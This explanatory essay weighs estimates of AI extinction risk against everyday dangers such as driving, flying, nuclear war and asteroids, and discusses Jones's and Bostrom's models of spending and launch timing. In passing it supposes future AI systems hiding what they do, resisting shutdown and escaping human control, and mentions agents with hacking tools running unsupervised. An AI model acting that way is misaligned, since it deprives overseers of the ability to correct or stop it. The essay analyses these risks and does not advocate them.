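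The 5.3% comes from British life tables, which count deaths from every cause, including car crashes and suicides, so "natural causes" is the wrong name for it. He estimated that no single cause accounts for more than a quarter of deaths. A quarter of 5.3% is 1.3%, which would make AI nearly three times as likely to kill him as any other single cause. Even at the American road-death rate, the risk from driving over 30 years is 0.32%, less than a tenth of his figure for AI.

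One reader objected that Carlsmith's figure was for existential catastrophe, mainly humanity losing power, and not for death. Treating the two as the same is also Leigh's mistake. If half of the catastrophes killed everyone and the rest killed nobody, the risk of dying from AI would be 1.85%, and AI would account for 26% of deaths. It would still be the most likely single cause of death, unless fewer than about 36% of the catastrophes killed everyone.

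Another reader argued that such a speculative estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low, so the 41% could be anything from about 6% to 87%. The table also shows results based on the 2022 tournament's forecasts, assuming that the risk is spread evenly up to 2100.

| AI estimate | Chance that AI kills him within 30 years | AI's share of his risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| His own | 3.7% | 41% |
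| Half of catastrophes kill everyone | 1.85% | 26% |
| Ten times lower | 0.37% | 6.5% |
| Ten times higher | 37% | 87% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 1.2% | 18% |
| Superforecasters | 0.15% | 2.7% |

He replied that life tables are uncertain too, because they assume that today's death rates will continue, with no great medical advances and no major war. An uncertain estimate may be too high or too low, so he saw no reason to prefer a different one. He also doubted that a range around a probability has a clear meaning, because a probability already expresses uncertainty. He thought governments ought to be able to compare the risk of nuclear war with everyday dangers, even though estimates of that risk are poor.

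For someone deciding what to do, much of this is right. A person who gives equal weight to 0.37%, 3.7% and 37% should act as if the risk were their average, 13.7%, so being unsure by a factor of ten in both directions raises the risk from 3.7% to 13.7%. But his claim was about how AI ranks against other causes of death, and that ranking depends on the estimate. At 0.37%, AI falls below the leading ordinary causes. He conceded that the 7.9% was the least certain number in the calculation, and that most people who produce such estimates already take the danger seriously.

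The most damaging objection came from a reader who added nuclear war to the man's spreadsheet. The reader assumed a 0.39% chance each year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and a 50% chance that a person in Britain would die in it. Over 30 years that is a 5.7% risk of death, higher than the 3.7% from AI. On those figures, nuclear war was the most likely reason for him to die young. He had considered only extinction, where AI dominates most forecasts, and had forgotten that a war could kill him without killing everybody. He accepted the point and added a warning to his post.

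His choice of question also makes AI look more dangerous by comparison, as he acknowledged. Few 23-year-olds die within 30 years, so even a modest new danger makes up a large share of their total risk of death. Over a whole lifetime, the chance of dying of something approaches 100%, while the AI risk in his model cannot exceed 7.9%.

### The aircraft that might crash

Campaigners now compare AI with flying more often than with driving. In *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, asks readers whether they would be a passenger on a new plane's test flight if engineers thought it had a 14% chance of crashing. PauseAI gives 14% as AI researchers' average estimate of the chance that superintelligence, once built, will lead to "very bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)".

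This figure has familiar weaknesses. It is a mean, not a median, it specifies no date, and "very bad outcomes" need not kill anyone. It is also conditional on someone building superintelligence. That condition is less of a problem here than in a comparison with driving, because a test flight is also a single event that someone can decide not to begin.

In September 2026 the comparison reached a much larger audience. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed with him and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" within a few years, and that senior staff were generally the most concerned. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of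 safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company still didn't know how to make it safe.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. A very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI had 6.1 million in 2024. Lichtenberg suggests that Americans were readier to listen because they had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence about the size of the risk.

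#### What the aircraft adds

The aircraft comparison is of little use for judging the size of the risk. Passengers already know that airliners are extremely safe. One passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings on airlines worldwide between 2018 and 2022, according to the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett. A plane with a 10% chance of crashing would be more than a million times as dangerous, but people would know to stay off it without being told the ratio.

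The aircraft comparison adds an argument about conduct. In Axios' version, the plane's makers think it may kill everyone aboard and cannot fix it, but they carry on. Most people believe that an engineer in that position must ground the plane, and that passengers who have heard the warning may refuse to board. With AI, nobody can opt out of the risk. The argument therefore assumes, roughly, that people who think their product might kill others have a duty to stop until they can show it is safe or have the others' consent. That is much more plausible than the rule that anyone who refuses one risk must refuse every other risk of the same size. It also depends less on the exact estimate, since an airline would have to ground even a plane with a 1% chance of crashing.

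The comparison still equates two different kinds of estimate. An aircraft engineer's 10% would rest on tests of that design and on decades of accidents, whereas Hubinger's 10% is a judgement about systems that nobody has built. Axios notes that, inside a lab, 10% can simply mean that a researcher is very uncertain. Even so, a safety engineer who was too uncertain to rule out a 10% chance of a crash would also have to ground the plane, because aircraft manufacturers have to show that a design is safe. Regulators require any single failure that would destroy an airliner to be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. No AI company could meet a standard like that for superintelligence, so anyone who wants the rule applied strictly should acknowledge that they are asking for a ban.

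A passenger who refuses to board also loses little, because they can take another plane that is a million times safer. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure major diseases thinks that stopping it would lead to many deaths. For them, a better comparison is a dangerous operation that a sick patient may need.

Finally, grounding a plane removes the risk that it will crash, but one company that stops work on AI doesn't remove the danger if its rivals continue. PauseAI itself describes the companies as locked in a race that none of them can easily leave. The duty to stop the work may therefore fall mainly on governments, which can stop all the companies at once. This doesn't fully excuse a company that continues, since an airline would not be allowed to fly a faulty plane on the grounds that a competitor's was worse.

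Some of the anger in September came from people who don't believe the 10% figure. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent and threaten humanity's existence. He still wants the companies to stop building agents that have hacking tools and few safeguards and that run for days without supervision. He thinks they would lose almost no revenue by stopping, but this may be optimistic, because customers also want agents that can work alone for longer. Someone with a low p(doom) can therefore still want the companies to stop, because of the damage that existing agents do and how little it would cost to prevent it.

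### What people pay to avoid small risks

Even if AI is more dangerous than driving, we still have to decide how much to do about it. The Stanford economist Charles Jones took up that question in 2025 in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He also starts from everyday risks, but he uses what people pay to reduce them rather than how much risk they accept.

Economists can work out from wages how much money people require to accept a small risk of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each earn an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Together they receive $10 million a year for a risk that causes, on average, one extra death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and $10 million is a typical American figure. It equals $10 per micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Jones points out that, at this rate, avoiding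 a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year.

His second comparison is with COVID-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in lost economic activity in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. This argument is weaker because it assumes that the response was worth its cost, and because some of the lost activity came from frightened people staying at home rather than from a decision about what safety was worth.

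Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified even if we give no weight to future generations. In the United States, that would be about $300 billion a year. At $10 million per life, this spending would have to prevent 30,000 expected American deaths a year to be worthwhile, which means reducing each person's risk by about 88 micromorts. Preventing four-fifths of American road deaths would have the same value.

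Whether AI safety spending could achieve that depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of extinction is 10% within ten years, or about 10,500 micromorts a year, the money would only have to reduce the risk by a little under 1% of its size. On the AI experts' estimate of 3% by 2100, it would have to reduce it by nearly a quarter. On the superforecasters' 0.38%, the risk is only 49 micromorts a year, and even removing all of it would not be worth 1% of GDP. (These figures assume a constant yearly risk and count only American lives. Including people in other countries would make the spending easier to justify.)

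The price per micromort is also less reliable for large risks, because it comes from people's choices about small ones. At $10 per micromort, a person would have to pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance of death, which is more than most people have. Willingness to pay must therefore rise more slowly than the risk once the risk is large. Jones accounts for this with a model in which people give up some consumption to reduce the chance of extinction, and each further cut lowers their well-being more than the one before.

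The model also requires an estimate of how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk. If safety research works well, a lot of it is worth funding, but even a 10% chance of extinction doesn't justify funding research that achieves nothing. Road engineers can estimate the effect of a crash barrier by comparing deaths before and after they install it. There are no comparable data for AI extinction, so estimating the benefit of spending depends on judgement as much as estimating the risk does.

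## Judging claims that AI risk is small, or worth taking, beside everyday deaths

People who think AI risk is exaggerated, or worth accepting, cite the same everyday hazards as people who warn about it. Their arguments depend on how well past deaths predict future ones, and on how many deaths advanced AI could prevent.

### Deaths so far

AI has killed very few people compared with the 8 million or so who die on the roads or from tobacco every year. The number of deaths from AI depends partly on whether it includes people killed by weapons that use AI. Armies already use AI to identify targets and steer drones, as Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)*.

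Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, argues that engineers will make AI safe by gradual refinement, as they did with cars and aircraft. If so, the toll should stay low. In a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says mistakes along the way "may hurt some people" but will not wipe out humanity. He compares worrying about superhuman AI now to worrying about the safety of jet engines in 1920.

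A past death count is good evidence about next year's deaths if the hazard stays much the same and kills people in many separate accidents. In a year with 39,254 American road deaths, chance alone typically moves the total by only about 200 (the square root of the count), so the next year's toll will be similar unless cars, drivers or roads change.

Anyone alive to count human extinctions will count zero. If the risk were a constant 10% per decade, humanity would have had a 96% chance of surviving the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release. Under the superforecasters' estimate, the chance was 99.98%. Surviving those years therefore raises the odds of the superforecasters' estimate over the 10% estimate by only about 4%.

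The count is even weaker evidence if the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), this year's International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning on their own, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. So someone who fears later systems would also have expected few deaths so far. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so cigarettes looked fairly harmless when they first became popular. Atomic bombs had killed nobody before 6 August 1945.

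LeCun's argument is better than the bare count because it gives a reason to expect the future to resemble the past. It depends on whether AI's failures stay small enough to learn from, as car crashes have. The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 was such a failure, since nobody died and OpenAI could study what had gone wrong. But if a more capable system did the same, its makers might not have time to respond.

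### Less likely than an asteroid

LeCun has also compared the risk of AI extinction with hazards that few people worry about. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* gives his estimate as "less likely than an asteroid" and places it between the superforecasters' estimate and the yearly risk of a shark attack. PauseAI admits that many of the estimates on its list have no time limit, so they can't properly be ranked against a yearly risk. In September 2026, Axios quoted him as saying that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

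The two comparisons allow very different probabilities of AI catastrophe. A large asteroid has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of hitting the Earth in the coming century, and not every such impact would kill everyone. An AI risk below 1 in 120,000 would be at least 450 times lower than the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, and far below the risk of driving.

Comparing AI extinction with nuclear war, a risk people ignore, sets a much higher limit on how likely it could be. A reader added a 0.39% yearly chance of a nuclear exchange to the 23-year-old's spreadsheet, which comes to 3.8% over ten years. A tenth of that would count as "a lot less likely", but a 0.38% chance of AI extinction within ten years would still be over three times the break-even with American roads.

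Astronomers have spent decades searching for asteroids, so asteroids are also a poor example of an ignored hazard. Even if AI were no more dangerous than asteroids, that precedent would be a reason to study it.

LeCun told Axios that any estimate of p(doom) is a wild guess. Hinton, who is far more worried, has said much the same. But ranking AI below nuclear war, as LeCun does, requires at least a rough upper limit on that probability. His limit comes from his view of how engineers will build AI, so the comparison is only as reliable as that view.

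Yann LeCun also thinks that fear of AI does damage. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls warnings of extinction "extremely destructive", and the article says they are already harming teenagers' mental health. That would be a good reason to take care when talking to teenagers about AI, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

### Extrapolating from past disasters

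A more careful way to reach a tiny probability is to extrapolate from the sizes of past disasters. Suppose that disasters killing at least 0.01% of humanity happen once every ten years, and that disasters ten times as large are ten times as rare. Extinction is 10,000 times as large, so it should happen once every 100,000 years. If disasters ten times as large are instead a hundred times as rare, extinction should happen once every billion years. The result depends almost entirely on how quickly frequency falls with size, which is measured in disasters much smaller than extinction.

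One online analysis applied this kind of method to wars. In the worst year in its data, war killed about 0.3% of humanity. The analysis estimated by extrapolation that the yearly chance of a war causing extinction was about 6 in 100 trillion.

A reader suggested trying the method on asteroids. They have killed almost nobody in the past 200 years, so the method would make an impact that killed a billion people look practically impossible. But Morrison and colleagues estimated from craters that an impact that would kill over a quarter of humanity happens once every 500,000 years.

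The analyst replied that extrapolating from wars is less of a stretch than extrapolating from asteroids, because wars have come within a factor of about 330 of killing everyone, while recorded asteroid deaths fall short by a factor of at least 10 million. That is fair. The analyst also replied that physical models put the yearly chance of extinction from an asteroid at only about 2 in 100 trillion. That doesn't answer the reader, who had asked about a billion deaths, not extinction.

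The analyst also agreed that nobody should estimate AI risk from deaths in car accidents. Advanced AI is more like a new species than like a car, so past extinctions of species are a better guide. The choice of comparison matters because Freitas-Groff's estimate from new species was over a thousand times his estimate from asteroids and similar dangers.

Extrapolation works best when the feared event is a larger version of something in the data. A war fought with AI weapons might be a larger version of past wars, which the analyst still regards as good evidence that humanity would survive it. An AI system that escapes human control is not a larger version of a war or a car crash. Astronomers could use craters to make up for the lack of recorded deaths from asteroid impacts, but no comparable record exists for AI.

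### Everyday deaths as a reason to go ahead

The most serious argument for accepting the risk is that advanced AI could prevent everyday deaths. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing if its builders can control it.

A 2% chance of extinction means 0.02 × 8.3 billion = 166 million expected deaths. If AI prevented 60 million deaths a year, which is nearly every death in the world, it would make up for those expected deaths in 166 ÷ 60 = 2.8 years. If AI prevented 6 million a year, that would take 28 years.

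Deaths are also a poor unit here, because medicine can only postpone them. Someone whom AI saves from a heart attack this year and from cancer next year counts as two prevented deaths. Counting years of life avoids this problem. On Bostrom's figures, the average person has about 40 years left, so a 2% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 166 million × 40 = 6.6 billion years of life. How long AI would take to make up for that loss depends on how long the people it saves go on to live.

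| Extra years for each person saved | Years of life gained annually, at 60 million people saved | Time to match a 2% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 billion | 11 years |
| 40 | 2.4 billion | 2.8 years |
| 1,400 | 84 billion | 4 weeks |

Ten years is plausible if AI cures the diseases of old age one at a time, since most people who die are old. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is for a world where medicine can make old people young again.

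Driving and smoking add little to this argument. Together they cause about 13% of all deaths, and governments can already prevent many of those with speed limits and tobacco taxes. The argument depends on deaths that nobody yet knows how to prevent, most of which come from ageing.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during an operation but will certainly die without one.

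His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If it succeeds, he assumes that everyone will have the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

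This is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to the 40 a person would otherwise have left, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. A 2% risk would raise life expectancy if success added just ten months.

Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A critic pointed out that a plan certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass the test, because 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He is right, but this means nobody can cite the 97% as a risk worth taking.

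#### How long to wait

His later models allow for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people die in the meantime. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date gives the level of risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile:

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match the 40 years people have left on average.

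An annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for this purpose. It would mean over 200 million deaths a year instead of 62 million. The real rate is about 0.75%, because most people alive today will die decades from now. The table shows how much using the real rate changes the result.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below (2.5% die each year) | Launch once the risk is below (0.75% die each year) |
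|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Slow progress on safety favours an earlier launch, because waiting achieves little. Suppose the risk is 10% now and falls by a tenth each year. On Bostrom's death rate, the best choice is to launch at once, but on the real one it is to wait several years. (The real rate would rise slowly as the people alive today grow older.)

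Bostrom also tests other assumptions. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, although it is an even bet in the simple model. Allowing for that caution lengthens the best delay, and so does giving less weight to years in the distant future. If life after the launch is much better as well as longer, the best delay is shorter.

He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they can study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He says the analysis alone does not support any particular policy. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarised the paper less cautiously, under a heading that ended "so we should go for it".

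### Jones's break-even risks

Charles Jones, whose spending calculation appeared earlier, also asked how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, a working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) considers AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year of use. If extra wealth loses its value slowly as people get richer, the best plan is to use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best plan is never to start. Jones says he made up both yearly risks for illustration.

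In his second model, the extinction risk occurs only once, when AI is adopted. Without AI, growth is 2% a year and 1% of people die annually. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking for different benefits. Its rows differ in how fast the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer, which economists measure with γ.

| How fast extra wealth loses value | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
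|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Fastest (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because a rich person gains little from another dollar but loses everything by dying. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do, so they can justify a larger risk. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which can justify a risk of more than one in four.

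Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion. They find that a planner acting for humanity, with a realistic level of risk aversion, would often choose not to develop AI that can do all human work unless the chance of extinction could be cut to zero. The good outcome in their model is an economy that grows about as fast as computing power. Their conclusion fits Jones's finding that wealth alone justifies little risk, and it does not contradict his result about longer lives.

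### Whether the benefit would arrive

Both models assume that a successful launch cuts death rates straight away. Bostrom expects medical advances from systems just short of superintelligence to take time, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He thinks superintelligence would overcome much more of this delay, but nobody has shown that it could reverse ageing.

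Uncertainty about the benefit matters most if the benefit is modest. Suppose a successful launch has a one-in-ten chance of adding 20 years to the average life and otherwise adds nothing. Life expectancy after a successful launch is then 42 years rather than 40, so the break-even risk is 1 − 40/42, or 4.8%. That is above the AI experts' 3% but below Hubinger's 10%.

Someone on Bostrom's side could reply that a one-in-ten chance of living 1,400 years still gives a break-even of 77%. That is correct, but it relies on a small chance of an enormous gain. Häggström objected to the same kind of arithmetic when applied to enormous harms, because it could justify almost any sacrifice. Although one in ten is not a tiny chance, a reader who rejects such arithmetic for tiny chances of extinction should be wary of it here too.

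The benefit must also be something safer technology could not provide. If a specialised medical system could cure most cancers, the lives it saved would not count in favour of superintelligence. Bostrom accepts this, and says that waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence might make sense if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without it.

### Whether waiting lowers the risk

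Jones leaves waiting out of his model, but says it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. In *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), Houlden extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code, and pausing then came out as the best choice in some cases where it had not before.

Bostrom agrees that waiting can help but lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful developers or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously fast once it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. People who favour a pause can answer that most of these are reasons to design it well, and that a race between companies also leaves little time for safety work. Neither side has a measurement of *r*, the rate at which research reduces the risk, although the table above shows that the answer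 depends heavily on it.

### Whether future people count

Bostrom's paper counts only people alive now. In the forum version, he says he had planned to analyse future generations too but set this aside for later work that "might never get done". His earlier research, from 2003, found that even very long delays could be best for humanity if they made extinction less likely.

A year's delay would lead to at most about 62 million deaths. If 10¹⁶ future people each count as much as someone alive today, that delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by about 6 in a billion.

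Giving the future more weight can also raise the acceptable risk, as Jones found in his model of unlimited wealth. If AI did nothing for health, the extra weight lowered the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% (with γ = 2). If AI also halved the death rate, the extra weight raised it from about 30% to 91%, because all the future generations would live longer too. But in that model, people have only one chance to adopt AI. If they could wait and build it more safely, future generations could have the longer lives without the 91% risk.

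Delaying AI carries risks even if you care only about humanity's survival, since nuclear war or a pandemic could happen in the meantime. Binder (2021) weighed those dangers against the risk from AI in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, and was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could turn out to be rational.

### Who consents

The patient in Bostrom's comparison decides for himself whether to have an operation that could kill only him, whereas launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who would refuse.

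People's interests differ, as Bostrom acknowledges. If success added 20 years to everyone's life, the break-even risk would be 67% for someone with 10 years left and 25% for someone with 60. He concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving their interests extra weight would shorten the delay further. But they may also care about their grandchildren. Häggström, who is 58 and so has less time to wait than most people, calls Bostrom's case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

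Supporters of a launch can reply that waiting also imposes a choice on others. A person dying of cancer who would accept a 10% risk can't take it alone, and may die before anyone else agrees to it. This is a fair objection to treating delay as neutral, but it doesn't give a small group the right to choose for everyone. Binder also gives a reason to worry about who would be in that group. People who care only about their own survival have reason to accept larger risks than would be best for humanity, so a developer who hopes to live for centuries may want to launch too early even if he has estimated the danger correctly.
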